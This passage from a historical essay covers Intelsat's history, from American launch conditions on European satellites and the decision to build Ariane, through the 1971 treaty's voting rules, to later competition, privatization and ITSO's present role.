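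European governments could not afford both. Théo Lefèvre, the Belgian minister who led their delegation, therefore asked in September 1970 for a guarantee of American launches without political conditions. U. Alexis Johnson, an under secretary of state, replied on 2 October that if Europe paid for a substantial part of the programme, the United States would sell it launches for any peaceful purpose consistent with international agreements. The Americans had in mind at least 10 percent of the shuttle's development cost, or about $1 billion over ten years.

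Those agreements included the permanent Intelsat treaty, which was still in draft. Under it, an assembly of all member countries would judge whether a proposed regional system would do Intelsat significant economic harm. Alexis Johnson promised a launch unless the assembly made a negative finding, regardless of how the United States voted. The Europeans took this to mean that only a two-thirds vote against them could stop a launch. On that reading, if all 77 members voted, it would take 52 votes to stop a launch, so Europe would need only 26 supporters to prevent that. Fifteen of Intelsat's first 19 signatories had been European.

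Comsat's president, Joseph Charyk, objected in a letter of 29 December. Alexis Johnson replied the following month in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, arguing that Comsat and Intelsat would also benefit if Europe abandoned its rocket. But he accepted a stricter reading of the treaty, under which supporters of a regional system needed two-thirds of the assembly, so Europe now needed 52 votes instead of 26. Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility" that Europe could win them if the United States was opposed. The stricter reading therefore gave Washington something close to a veto over European satellites.

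Comsat had earlier been less strict. In November 1968, according to O'Malley and O'Connell, one of its officials recommended voting for a European proposal that would have required regional systems only to consult Intelsat. But the proposal did not include a guaranteed American launch.

When the Europeans learned of the new reading in February 1971, they protested that nothing in the earlier talks supported it. NASA's acting head, George Low, had already warned that the new reading would "effectively kill" European participation unless the United States promised in advance to support a European satellite. Clay Whitehead, who ran the White House telecommunications office, disliked the whole bargain and thought the United States would be giving away its rockets and know-how "at 10 cents on the dollar".

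In March 1971, William Rogers's *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* described launch guarantees as the most difficult political issue in the talks. Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, replied in August in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that the United States would no longer make launches depend on Europe joining the shuttle programme. Alexis Johnson told Lefèvre this in September, but kept the two-thirds rule. In October 1972, the White House's *Launch Assurance Policy* extended the assurances to all countries.

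The Americans gave up their best chance of ending the European rocket when they separated the two issues, though the chance was probably never very good. According to Krige and Russo's *A History of the European Space Agency* (2000), British and French ministers drew opposite conclusions from the offer in November 1970. The British minister expected a "reasonable American response" to any launch request and saw no need for a European rocket. The French minister thought it would be cheaper and safer to build one than to join a still undefined American programme. In June 1972 NASA withdrew the tug from the offer. The only remaining part that interested the Europeans was a laboratory that would fly inside the shuttle.

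### How far did American terms lead to Ariane?

The improved rocket, Europa II, flew once, on 5 November 1971, and broke up after two and a half minutes. Aubinière led the inquiry, which found that nobody had been in overall technical charge and that the wiring of the third stage violated basic rules. In September 1972, CNES proposed a replacement, later named Ariane. It used the first stage designed for Europa III, a more powerful rocket that ELDO had been planning, and needed little new technology. CNES estimated its cost at 1.7 billion francs, while Europa III would have cost more than 3 billion.

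The same month, NASA restated its terms for Symphonie. It would launch a purely experimental satellite unconditionally, but owners who wanted to keep the option of commercial use would need Intelsat's clearance as the Americans interpreted it. French and German negotiators went to Washington early in 1973 and found no flexibility. The German negotiator Herman Strub wrote "Es ist schwer!" ("That's tough!") in the margin of the American document. European ministers approved Ariane on the night of 31 July 1973.

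In *The genesis of Ariane 1*, the rocket's manufacturer, ArianeGroup, traces the impetus for Ariane to the American refusal to launch Symphonie without a "draconian non-compete clause". André Lebeau, a former president of CNES, wrote that if the United States had sold the two launches without special conditions, Ariane's supporters could never have got it approved. Peter Creola, a Swiss space official, called the effect of Nixon's 1972 policy decisive.

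Krige and Russo give the American terms less weight. They write that some French officials were convinced, "or convinced themselves", that they could not rely on the United States, and that the inept American handling of Symphonie gave these officials a crucial argument. On this view, the Americans strengthened a case that the French were already making.

The dates support Krige and Russo. A European planning committee under the French engineer Jean-Pierre Causse had called for an independent rocket in December 1967, before NASA had answered any request about Symphonie. The committee expected the Americans to restrict launches of communications satellites, so the 1965 policy may have had some influence. But it also argued that Europe would permanently lose its position if it stopped building rockets. Europe also had an industrial motive. Hermann Bondi, a former head of the European Space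 Research Organisation, pointed out in March 1971 that the United States supplied 52 percent of Intelsat's capital but received 92 percent of its spending.

The differences between European governments are stronger evidence that American policy cannot by itself explain the decision to build a European rocket. All of them faced the same American terms, but most did not want to build one. Britain thought it was a waste of money. West Germany had been one of the rocket's keenest supporters, but turned towards the shuttle laboratory after Europa II failed. The German government decided that the United States would probably agree to launch all but a few satellites, so a European rocket was not worth its cost. Only France and Belgium supported the rocket throughout.

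France got its partners' money by paying for their projects. West Germany wanted the laboratory, now called Spacelab, and Britain wanted a maritime communications satellite, Marots. At five in the morning on 1 August, after a night of bargaining, ministers agreed to share the costs like this:

| Share of cost (%) | Ariane | Spacelab | Marots |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 62.5 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| West Germany | About 18.5 | 52.55 | 20.0 |
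| Britain | About 2.5 | 6.3 | 56.0 |
| "Italy and others" | 6.0 | 21.1 | 8.0 |

Italy had not been able to commit itself, so the ministers invented the last line to cover the shortfall.

Lebeau may still be right about Paris. Not everyone in the French government wanted a rocket, and European rockets had been costing more than twice as much as American ones. Supporters' best answer to that objection was that Europe couldn't count on American launches, and a firm American offer would have removed it. The American terms probably helped them win the argument at home, and the bargain over Spacelab and Marots then brought in the other governments.

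### Intersputnik

The United States did not have this leverage over the Soviet Union, which had its own rockets. In 1968 O'Malley and O'Connell worried that the Soviets would put a satellite over the Indian Ocean and share it with countries such as Egypt, India, Cambodia and Madagascar. They thought relaxing the American policy on regional systems would make this easier.

The Soviet Union founded Intersputnik in Moscow on 15 November 1971, three months after the permanent Intelsat treaty opened for signature. The other founders were Poland, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria, Mongolia and Cuba. Each member had one vote, however much it used the system. This addressed the Soviet delegates' 1964 complaint about votes based on telephone traffic. Moscow gave up little by accepting equal votes, because the system ran on Soviet satellites that the other members could not have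 replaced.

Intersputnik's equal votes did not attract many countries. It started six years after Early Bird, and Intelsat soon had earth stations even in India and Madagascar. A country that wanted to call North America, Western Europe or Japan needed Intelsat anyway, so Intersputnik could only be an addition. Its technology was also less convenient, because its first satellites, the Molniya type, followed long elliptical orbits and ground antennas had to track them across the sky. Intersputnik did not use geostationary satellites until 1978. India and Cambodia eventually joined, and Intersputnik still exists as a commercial operator with 25 members, several of which are leaving.

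Intersputnik's record suggests that Intelsat needed little protection from a rival with poorer service and fewer people to call. The European systems that the United States worked hardest to restrain were potentially more serious competitors, because Europe had much of the world's international traffic.

### What refusal gained and cost

No Western country or group of countries ran a commercial international satellite system outside Intelsat during its first ten years. American policy was only part of the reason. European governments argued until December 1971 before deciding to develop a communications satellite, and their Europa rocket never put a satellite into orbit.

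The American launch terms did not delay Symphonie much. AAAR records that work on the two flight models began only at the end of 1972 and finished in 1974 and 1975. By then Europa II had been cancelled, and the Soviet Union had said it could not launch before 1976. *Launching of French-German Symphonie communications satellites* (1974), in the Treaties and Other International Acts Series, records that France and West Germany accepted the American conditions in notes exchanged on 21 and 24 June 1974. NASA launched one satellite that December and the other in August 1975. According to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*, the contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian use. The United States therefore kept Symphonie out of Intelsat's market, but French and German firms still learned how to build an advanced geostationary satellite.

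The restrictions later worked against the United States. Its control over launches lasted only as long as no other Western country had a suitable rocket, and each restriction gave the Europeans another reason to build one. Under a 1971 agreement among themselves, European satellite projects would buy a European rocket only if it cost no more than 125 percent of the American price, but that limit would no longer apply if the United States refused a launch.

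The United States handled Japan differently. Under a presidential directive, *National Security Decision Memorandum 306*, it would export technology no more advanced than that of satellites in orbit in 1969, and in return Japan could not launch satellites for other countries without American approval. These terms made it hard for Japan to become a competitor. A similar offer probably would not have satisfied France, which had refused to depend on American goodwill in this way.

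Intelsat itself became an early customer for Ariane. According to a participant's account in Via Satellite (2026), the Europeans won its first order in 1977, which made it easier to argue for a company to sell the rocket commercially. That company, Arianespace, launched PanAmSat's first satellite in June 1988 (Arianespace 2005). PanAmSat was one of the private competitors to Intelsat that the United States had approved in the 1980s. By the mid-1990s Ariane had most of the world's commercial launch market. Intelsat gained a second supplier, while American rocket makers lost business and the American government lost its leverage.

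It is not clear that rival systems threatened Intelsat enough to justify discouraging them. In 1971, American officials assessed a European plan for telephone, data and television service within Europe, with only the television service reaching as far as North Africa and the Middle East. They concluded that it would do Intelsat "measurable, but not significant" economic harm.

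## How did the United States lose its majority and Comsat its management role?

The test of "significant" economic harm came from a new treaty that Intelsat's members began negotiating in early 1969. Under that treaty, the United States gave up its voting majority, and Comsat gave up its open-ended right to run the system.

### More members, smaller quotas

Histories give different numbers of founders because they count different things. Eleven countries signed on the first day, 20 August 1964. Nineteen had attended the final conference and appear in the agreement's list of quotas. Nineteen had also signed by the end of 1964, but they included Israel, which is not in the original list, so at least one listed country had not yet signed. The figure of eighteen may come from leaving the United States out of the list. In Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), Washburn, who led the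 American delegation from December 1969, recalled eleven initial members and "around 18 or 19" founders.

Intelsat had 63 members by November 1968. Washburn remembered 69 members when the talks began and 79 when they ended, and the total passed 80 in 1973. He attributed the growth to the spread of earth stations.

As new members joined, every founder's quota shrank by the same proportion. Britain's had fallen from 8.4 to 7.32 percent by late 1968, so the American quota must have fallen from 61 to about 53.2 percent. The new members then held about 12.8 percent, just enough to give the United States the extra votes it needed on the most important matters without help from any other founder.

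The 17 percent limit on newcomers still protected the American majority in October 1967, when the United States itself put that majority at risk by proposing to base each member's share on its actual use of the satellites. It also proposed that no member should cast more than 50 percent of the votes. American officials therefore seem to have accepted before the conference that they would no longer win ordinary votes alone, but they still wanted to be able to block decisions and to keep Comsat as manager.

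### What the members wanted

The Interim Committee's report on permanent terms had more than 600 numbered paragraphs, many of them graded by level of support, from unanimous agreement to a single proposal. *INTELSAT Conference Issues* had predicted in October 1968 that the Committee would leave many of the difficult questions open, partly because of "the human desire to postpone decisions or showdowns".

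The United States wanted to keep a governing body much like the Committee, with about 18 seats and votes based on investment. It was willing to add an assembly of all members, the kind of meeting Welch had refused in 1964, provided the assembly didn't run anything. American negotiators were to offer whatever they could to add to the assembly's "prestige and sense of reality". Comsat would remain manager until the governing body proposed a replacement and the assembly agreed.

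European governments wanted the assembly to be the supreme organ and Intelsat to have legal personality, meaning that it could sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name. Under the interim agreements it was only a joint venture, and Comsat signed its contracts. Switzerland and France pressed hardest for legal personality. The FCC had interfered in the Intelsat III programme, and they thought such an organization would be better protected from a member's domestic regulator.

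The Europeans disagreed about whether there should be a single global system. France, with some support from Belgium, opposed one, and the alternative under discussion was a federation of separately owned regional systems. According to *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, most other European governments were hostile to the French position but reluctant to say so openly. The Americans thought the British had done the most serious thinking.

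Canada wanted to give the assembly more power than the United States liked. The assembly would have chosen the governing body every two years, appointed the manager and approved the quotas. Australia proposed a separate conference for governments, alongside an assembly for other business. Japan was content with a joint venture at first and thought legal personality could come later if Intelsat needed it.

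Developing countries wanted more say than their small traffic entitled them to. In June 1968 the United States proposed that any five members could share a seat on the governing body, however small their investment. Under that rule, the thirteen Arab countries that shared one seat could have had two. American officials estimated that giving work to European firms had added $4.4 million to the cost of Intelsat IV, and members with no space industry helped pay this extra cost. In September 1968 Argentina proposed compensating those members with technical assistance, but no other member supported this.

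### Twenty-seven months of talks

Leonard Marks, the first head of the American delegation, thought one conference would be enough. It opened in Washington in late February 1969, and the Americans proposed to finish by 21 March. Sixteen European governments had already objected to the deadline. They also wanted decisions by consensus, so that members that had invested large sums would not have to accept new terms against their will.

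American officials were willing to seek consensus but wanted a vote as a last resort, with one vote for each country and a two-thirds majority on matters of substance. They had rejected weighted voting because other members would resent it and critics would see it as proof that the United States meant to dominate Intelsat. The United States therefore could not use its quota to impose a text, though it could refuse to sign one.

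President Nixon wanted his own chairman and chose William Scranton, a former governor of Pennsylvania who had just declined to become Secretary of State. Scranton agreed to serve only until the end of 1969, which Nixon thought would be long enough. Washburn then took over the delegation, and the other countries soon elected him chairman of the whole negotiation. Governments met in full conference again in early 1970 and in the spring of 1971 and worked on drafts in between.

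Washburn told Seavey that the breakthrough came in May 1970, when Japan and Australia put together a package of solutions to several disputes. The two countries were well placed to do this because they were outside the European bloc and, in 1968, had both generally supported the American idea of a joint venture while leaving room for the European idea. A package also let each side accept a loss on one question in return for a gain on another. The members resolved the last disputes with a second, smaller package on 20 May 1971.

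The negotiators spent much of their time on how soon Intelsat's own staff should replace Comsat, how many staff there should be, and whether members could have regional satellites. Washburn found France the most difficult country throughout, and "very vocal", though it never threatened not to sign.

The treaty opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1971, seven years to the day after the interim agreements. Washburn recalled that some 54 countries were represented.

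The new treaty could replace the interim agreements once two-thirds of their members had approved it, provided these members held at least two-thirds of the quotas. The second condition gave the United States a veto, since it held more than half. An American draft of February 1969 had required 80 percent of the quotas, which would have let the Europeans block the treaty as well, because together they held about 27 percent.

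The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), the officially registered text of the treaty, lists when each country approved it. Most of those that committed themselves on the first day were developing countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Morocco and Sudan. Argentina, Iran, the Philippines, South Korea and Jamaica did not approve it until 12 to 14 December 1972, and it took effect sixty days later, on 12 February 1973. Italy and West Germany completed their approval only that summer.

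### How the new Board voted

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) set each member's investment share equal to its percentage of all use of Intelsat's satellites, subject to a small minimum. It also replaced the Interim Committee with a Board of Governors, which was to have about twenty members, each representing one large investor or a group of smaller ones. Up to five more governors could each represent a group of at least five small investors from the same region, whatever the group's combined share.

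A governor's votes came only from the part of the investment share that reflected international traffic and a few kinds of domestic traffic, such as calls across the sea. The United States could count calls to Hawaii, but it could not gain votes by sending calls between New York and Chicago through Intelsat.

No governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, though a member with a larger investment share would still have to pay for all of it. The treaty divided the excess votes equally among the other governors, which helped the smallest most in proportion to their shares. Suppose the Board had 25 governors and the American share was 52 percent. The 12 excess points would be split 24 ways, giving each of the other governors half a point. A governor representing five countries with 0.05 percent each would go from 0.25 to 0.75 percent of the votes, while one representing a country with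 7 percent would go only to 7.5.

The Board was to try for unanimity. If it failed, there were two ways to pass a decision of substance:

- At least four governors voted for it, and together they held at least two-thirds of all the votes.
- All the governors except three, or more, voted for it, however few votes they held.

With 40 percent of the votes, the United States needed another 26.7 points and the support of at least three other governors to pass anything by the first route. It could block that route alone, because the other governors had only 60 percent between them. To block the second route, it needed three other governors on its side, because 22 governors on a Board of 25 could overrule it.

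The second route removed the American veto and gave small members a new kind of influence. When the United States was looking for three allies to block a decision, a governor for five countries with almost no traffic counted as much as the British governor. A united Europe, by contrast, could easily find four governors, but it also needed more than a third of the votes to block the first route.

These were the main changes from the interim agreements:

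| | 1964 | 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| A member's share | Based on forecast traffic | Based on actual use |
| American vote | 61%, and never below 50.6% | No more than 40% |
| Passing an ordinary decision | More than half of the votes cast | Two-thirds of all votes and four governors, or all governors but three |
| Passing an important decision | 12.5 points more than the largest member's vote (8.5 in some cases) | The same as for an ordinary decision |
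| What the United States could do alone | Pass ordinary decisions and block important ones | Neither |
| Seats for small members | Groups needed 1.5% | Some groups of five could sit with any share |
| Meetings of all members | None | One for governments and one for operators |
| Legal form | Joint venture | Organization with legal personality |
| Manager | Comsat, with no end date | Comsat until 1979, then Intelsat's own executive |
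| Contracts | Best equipment at the best price; if bids were comparable, spread by quota | Best mix of quality, price and delivery; if bids were equal, encourage worldwide competition |
| Separate systems | No specific rule | Consultation, followed by a recommendation |

The contract rule was closer to what the Americans wanted than the old one, because it dropped the aim of spreading work by quota.

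### Two assemblies with limited powers

The final structure kept Australia's idea of separating governments from operators. The Assembly of Parties represented governments and met every two years. The Meeting of Signatories represented the investing bodies, such as Comsat and the British Post Office, and met every year. Each member had one vote in both, and substantive decisions needed two-thirds of those voting.

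The treaty called the Assembly of Parties Intelsat's "principal organ", but on general policy the Assembly could mostly only give views and recommendations. It could, however, decide on amendments to the treaty, confirm the head of the organization and approve the structure of the permanent management. The Meeting of Signatories set general rules for approving earth stations, allotting capacity and setting charges, which the Board then applied. The Meeting could also raise the limit on members' capital contributions if the Board recommended an increase.

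Neither body could take over the Board's work, because the treaty barred each organ from interfering with another's powers. The Board still adopted budgets, approved contracts and planned satellites, so the United States had kept most practical decisions in a body with weighted votes, as it had wanted in 1968. Washburn thought developing countries were satisfied because they now had a voice at several levels, including on the Board.

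### How Comsat was to hand over management

The treaty immediately divided the manager's job between a Secretary General and Comsat. The Board would appoint the Secretary General to handle finance, administration and legal representation. Comsat would provide technical and operational management under a six-year contract. The Secretary General could observe Comsat's major contract negotiations but could not take part in them or supervise Comsat.

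A Director General was to replace the Secretary General by the end of 1976. Comsat would then report to the Board through this new chief executive, who would supervise its work. Meanwhile, the Board would study permanent arrangements, using reports by at least three management consultants from different parts of the world. The Assembly had to choose a structure within five years of the treaty taking effect, and Comsat's contract would end after six years, in February 1979.

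The Director General also had to contract out technical and operational work "to the maximum extent practicable", with due regard to cost. Under the treaty, the contractors could be of various nationalities or could be a company owned by Intelsat, and the treaty didn't guarantee Comsat anything after 1979. Washburn nevertheless described the work as going to Comsat, and saw it as a way for Comsat to keep a long-term role.

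### Article XIV and separate systems

The American draft of February 1969 would have forbidden members to use any satellites except Intelsat's for international public services such as telephone calls. A member that broke this rule could have lost its rights after three months and its membership after six. If the Europeans insisted on regional systems, the American fallback was to allow those that served a compact area and that the governing body found technically and economically compatible with Intelsat.

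The final treaty permitted separate systems and only required consultation. Article XIV treated them according to their purpose:

| Purpose of the satellites | Whom to consult | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic public services | The Board | Technical compatibility |
| International public services | The Assembly, through the Board | Technical compatibility, significant economic harm to Intelsat, and effects on direct links between members |
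| Specialized services, such as navigation or weather | The Assembly, through the Board | Technical compatibility |
| National security only | Nobody | Nothing |

The Board or the Assembly had six months to give its findings, which were only recommendations. Washburn said the negotiators argued for a long time about penalties for ignoring the findings before deciding to have none. His account may slightly overstate members' freedom, because Article XVI let the Assembly expel a country that failed to meet "any obligation" of the treaty, presumably including the duty to consult. A country that consulted and then ignored the advice was much safer from expulsion.

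Article XIV also did not specify whether a two-thirds vote of the Assembly was needed to find a system harmful or to find it harmless, which left room for the stricter reading the United States took in the launch talks. The Assembly's recommendation was not legally binding, but it mattered a great deal to a country that needed an American rocket.

### Why did Washington accept?

The promise made in 1964 explains why there was a conference but not why the Americans conceded so much, since the old terms would have continued if the talks had failed. In January 1969 the Europeans cited the indefinite life of the interim agreements as a reason not to hurry, so they probably did not think delay would weaken their position.

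Washburn thought Comsat gave way because its "very progressive management" saw change as inevitable. In his account, more countries were joining and their traffic was growing faster than America's, so the American share would fall anyway. This is only partly right, because traffic would affect the share only if shares were tied to use, as the United States proposed. That proposal could also save the United States money, since under a fixed quota it might have to keep paying for more than half of a system that others increasingly used.

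The Americans also needed the other members to bring their traffic to Intelsat and to treat it as the world's system. In 1968, American officials wanted to avoid the impression of "an exclusive club, dominated by the U.S." Some argued that a permanent American veto would discourage the Soviet bloc from joining. Keeping the old terms would have preserved American control of Intelsat but might have pushed some members towards systems of their own.

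In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), the political scientist Phillip Lipscy argues that countries find it easier to change an international institution when they have good alternatives to it. Europe's alternatives were improving. France and West Germany were building Symphonie, and European firms were gaining experience from work on Intelsat's own satellites. Foreign firms' share of that work rose from 0.9 percent for Intelsat II to about 6.6 percent for Intelsat III and at least 27 percent for Intelsat IV, though some of the rise was a political concession, as Comsat had accepted a higher price to include European firms.

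Still, Europe could not leave in 1971, because it had no working rocket. The theory fits only if the Americans were bargaining over what Europe might be able to do in ten years, which seems plausible for a treaty with no end date. It also helps that the United States could lose votes in Intelsat and still control launches for some years.

The American government and Comsat also had different interests, for example over whether Intelsat should have legal personality. Comsat argued that this was unnecessary and could cost the company about $5 million a year in lost tax deductions. State Department lawyers thought the government could solve the tax problem, and that the Europeans had a reasonable case if Intelsat was going to manage itself. The treaty gave Intelsat legal personality.

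Comsat had members on the delegation, and John Johnson, who had negotiated for it in 1964, again argued its case. Washburn recalled that John Johnson fought hard but moved on when he lost a point. The delegation settled most disputes internally or with U. Alexis Johnson at the State Department, but once had to go to the White House. Washburn thought James McCormack, Comsat's chairman for part of the talks, took the outcome as a personal defeat. According to Seavey, U. Alexis Johnson wrote in his memoir that it was unclear until the very end whether Comsat would sign. Washburn did not remember any real doubt, though he was speaking 14 years later about a negotiation he had chaired and was proud of.

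The American draft of February 1969 still included the veto, though officials no longer expected to keep it. They may have left it in to trade for Comsat's future as manager. The final treaty dropped the veto and gave Comsat six more years as manager, so both sides got something they had wanted, whether or not they explicitly traded one for the other. But Comsat gained only those extra years, while the US government kept the largest single vote, the headquarters in Washington and control of the rockets.

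## What happened to Intelsat after 1973, and did it succeed?

Comsat's role as manager ended in 1979, and its share of Intelsat kept shrinking as other countries' traffic grew. *The Great Satellite Shootout* (Cowhey and Aronson, 1985) put the share at 23 percent. By then Intelsat had 109 members and carried about two-thirds of all telecommunications traffic across the oceans, with undersea cables carrying most of the rest. But roughly half of Intelsat's traffic still began or ended in the United States, so an American decision to use other satellites would matter more than any American vote on the Board.

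### The first exceptions to a single system

The United States began allowing competition in domestic satellites before the permanent treaty took effect. In 1968 President Johnson's task force on communications recommended giving them all to Comsat, because it expected one large system to be cheapest. Early in 1970 the Nixon White House advised the FCC against a Comsat monopoly, and the FCC let several companies compete. Snow (1984), in *Competition by Private Carriers in International Commercial Satellite Traffic*, sees this as the turning point in American policy, more than a decade before a company challenged Intelsat.

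Intelsat tried to attract other countries' domestic traffic with a low price. It normally charged everyone the same price, which it set by dividing the cost of a service by the number of units it expected to sell. But in 1973, at Algeria's request, it began leasing spare transponders (the parts of a satellite that receive a band of signals and send it back down) for domestic use at $1 million a year, and later at $800,000. Intelsat could take the capacity back if it needed it, but had never done so by 1984, when 31 countries had leases. Snow suggests that Intelsat was partly trying to stop countries from launching their own satellites. If so, the possibility of competition was already lowering prices.

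Regional systems had to pass the treaty's test of "significant economic harm". By 1985 Intelsat had approved five arrangements, including Arabsat for the Arab states, Indonesia's Palapa-B, and Eutelsat for Europe. The European telephone administrations had said they would not use satellites unless they could have their own, so Intelsat apparently concluded it had nothing to lose by approving Eutelsat. Its own consultants admitted the criteria were muddled. But Intelsat talked Indonesia out of a regional satellite news service, so the test seems to have restrained single countries more than determined blocs.

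### Orion's application

On 11 March 1983 a small company called Orion asked the FCC for permission to launch a satellite over the Atlantic. A former FCC lawyer and a former congressional staffer had founded it, and it had no satellites and no known customers. It planned to sell or lease transponders to large firms for their internal communications. The firms would use their own dishes and not connect to the public telephone network. Four other companies soon applied.

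Orion argued that its service was "specialized", which the treaty exempted from the test of economic harm, and that it would create a new market instead of taking Intelsat's. Intelsat replied that internationally, any commercial sale of communications counted as a public service.

### How uniform prices invited competitors

Intelsat charged the same price for a given service on every route, however busy. Pelton, in *INTELSAT*, a defence of the organization from the mid-1980s, counts about 1,500 links between pairs of earth stations. The busiest tenth brought in about half of Intelsat's revenue, and the quietest half brought in less than 10 percent. A new competitor could serve only the busy routes, at a slightly lower price, which economists call cream-skimming.

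Invented figures can illustrate the problem. Suppose Intelsat has 900 circuits on a busy route and 100 on a thin one, and serving both costs $5 million a year. Its uniform price would be $5,000 a circuit. A newcomer could serve the busy route alone for $4 million, while serving only the thin route would cost Intelsat $2 million.

| | Busy route, per circuit | Thin route, per circuit | Total cost |
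|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat alone, one price | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5 million |
| A newcomer takes the busy route | $4,600 | $20,000 | $6 million |
| Intelsat alone, two prices | $4,400 | $10,400 | $5 million |

The newcomer makes a profit of $140,000, although its arrival adds $1 million to the total cost of the same service. Intelsat is a natural monopoly here, meaning that one supplier is cheaper than two:

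C(busy and thin) < C(busy) + C(thin), or 5 < 4 + 2

But it can defend that monopoly only if it charges a separate price on each route, because a newcomer can serve the busy route at a cost of about $4,444 a circuit. With separate prices, users of the thin route pay more than twice as much as before.

If the newcomer could serve the busy route for only $2.8 million, the total would fall to $4.8 million, and competition would save money. Snow points out that a newcomer's success does not by itself show which case applies; that depends on the real costs, which nobody knew. Snow's own preliminary estimates from the 1970s suggested that the Atlantic subsidized the Pacific and especially the Indian Ocean. A later study for a prospective competitor disagreed, and Snow judged that study and another done for Intelsat to be contradictory and inconclusive.

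### The case for and against letting rivals in

Intelsat's consultants predicted that the cost of using its satellites would rise by 15 to 36 percent if it lost its monopoly. Intelsat calculated that uniform prices benefited some sixty countries. It also doubted that Orion could keep its traffic separate from the public telephone network. A bank could receive a call from Europe on a private satellite circuit and pass it through its office switchboard to the local telephone network, and regulators would have trouble detecting this.

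Its strongest argument was about good faith, since the United States had persuaded other countries to invest in a single system and was now preparing to change the rules alone. More than seventy countries sent Washington letters or diplomatic notes of concern. In October 1983 the Assembly of Parties voted unanimously against Orion's plan. Pelton thought that if the Americans wanted a different Intelsat, they should renegotiate the treaty, as the members had done before.

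The critics blamed Intelsat's own choices for many of its difficulties. It preferred very large satellites, and between 1981 and 1983 it used on average only about half of its circuits. Its satellites were also low-powered, so they needed big, expensive earth stations that priced out many small users in poor countries. Intelsat and Orion both estimated that 90 percent of the cost of a transatlantic call was incurred on the ground. Designing satellites to work with small dishes could therefore save more money than making the satellites cheaper.

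Critics also thought the subsidy went to the wrong countries, since many with little traffic were not poor. Economists would usually prefer to let prices follow costs and give poor countries money directly. Snow thought this politically impossible. He regarded uniform prices as an extremely successful form of foreign aid, which conventional aid programmes seldom match.

The critics had the better case on innovation. Intelsat introduced a business service for small dishes and Vista, a cheap service for remote areas, at about the time competitors threatened to enter the market. Neither side could prove its claim about costs.

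### Why the founder opened the market

On 28 November 1984, President Reagan determined that separate international systems were "required in the national interest". The government barred them from connecting to the public telephone network and made each get permission from at least one foreign country. They also had to go through the treaty's consultation process, although the United States did not consider itself bound by the result.

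The main departments had agreed fairly easily to support competition. AT&T's domestic monopoly had just been broken up, and officials who thought competition was good at home saw little reason to oppose it abroad. The trade representative, William Brock, supported Orion as a symbol of free trade in services. The Defense Department and the CIA only wanted assurances about military communications.

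The main dispute was over whether Intelsat could compete by charging less on busy routes, as in the last row of the table. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency thought it should be allowed to. The State Department feared that Intelsat would use money from other services to undercut Orion. It also expected trouble if the United States sponsored a treaty amendment that would end a subsidy to other members.

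The United States had insisted on a single system in the 1960s and was therefore ending its own policy. According to Cowhey and Aronson, no government had seriously thought of challenging Intelsat's monopoly until Washington gave its preliminary approval. That seems right for traffic between continents, though France had opposed a single system since the 1960s. American interests had also changed. The American company that owned most of Intelsat in 1964 owned less than a quarter by 1984, and other American companies wanted to compete.

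### Fibre, and the end of the treaty organization

The ban on connecting to the telephone network protected Intelsat from other satellites but not from cables. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, TAT-8, opened in December 1988 and could carry about 40,000 calls at once. According to *INTELSAT* (Wear 1995), written by the organization's general counsel, competition from cables quickly reduced public telephone and similar switched traffic from 80 percent of Intelsat's revenue in 1988 to 52 percent in 1994. In 1992 an Intelsat channel still cost slightly less than one on a transatlantic cable and less than half as much as one on a Pacific cable, but Wear expected new cables to be significantly cheaper than Intelsat across both oceans by 1996.

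Rival satellites mostly competed for television and business customers. The harm that Intelsat had predicted Orion would cause therefore seems to have come more from cables, which no decision about satellites could have stopped.

Wear thought the treaty made it hard for Intelsat to respond to competition. Intelsat had to charge everyone equally, while its competitors could offer discounts. It traditionally sold only through its national members. Some of them now had to supply capacity to their own competitors, and the members found it harder to agree. Intelsat's competitors, however, complained that its legal privileges gave it an unfair advantage.

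In 1995 a working party favoured moving commercial business into a subsidiary and keeping the treaty organization for public duties. *Privatizing an International Cooperative* (Galloway 1996) reports that PanAmSat, by then an established rival, objected that a single spin-off would leave the market too concentrated. In 1998 Intelsat transferred five of its older satellites to a new Dutch company, New Skies. The US Congress wanted Intelsat to go further, and in the ORBIT Act of 2000 it threatened to restrict Intelsat's business in the United States unless it privatized. On 18 July 2001 the organization transferred its satellites and contracts to a private company, Intelsat, Ltd.

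Four private equity firms bought Intelsat in 2005 for $3.1 billion, and a year later Intelsat bought PanAmSat, its first big private rival. Intelsat filed for bankruptcy in May 2020 with more than $15 billion of debt and emerged in February 2022 with about $7 billion. SES, a satellite operator based in Luxembourg, completed its purchase of Intelsat on 17 July 2025 for $2.6 billion in cash (SES, 2025). SES had already bought New Skies, the competitor split off from Intelsat, in 2006, so one company now owned all three businesses.

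### What remains of the treaty

The treaty organization still exists as ITSO, with 149 member states. Its job is to ensure that the company keeps three promises from 2001: to maintain global coverage and connections, to serve the poor or thinly connected "lifeline" customers it inherited, and to give access without discrimination. The company pays for ITSO, so member states are charged nothing (ITSO 2026).

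This gave the company power over its own supervisor. From 2019 Intelsat refused to provide the funding, and it also stopped supplying all the information it had agreed to give. ITSO began arbitration, which the bankruptcy then suspended. ITSO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) says ITSO could not assess whether Intelsat had fully met its obligations that year. SES has since agreed to fund ITSO through fiscal year 2028.

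ITSO's main leverage comes from the orbital positions and radio frequencies that its members let the old Intelsat use, which the United States and Britain now license to the company. Since 2017 the treaty has provided that if the company goes bankrupt or gives up a frequency, only an operator that accepts similar public duties may use that frequency. ITSO still seems unsure how well this rule would work, because its *Tentative Agenda* (2025), for an assembly in autumn 2026, includes a legal opinion on why an American bankruptcy court could not release the company from its promises.

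Members still care about the service. In October 2026, France warned about the future of Intelsat 18 after December, a satellite that French overseas territories rely on (Belzamine, *Télécommunications : la France défend le maintien de la couverture satellitaire mondiale*).

### Did it meet its aims?

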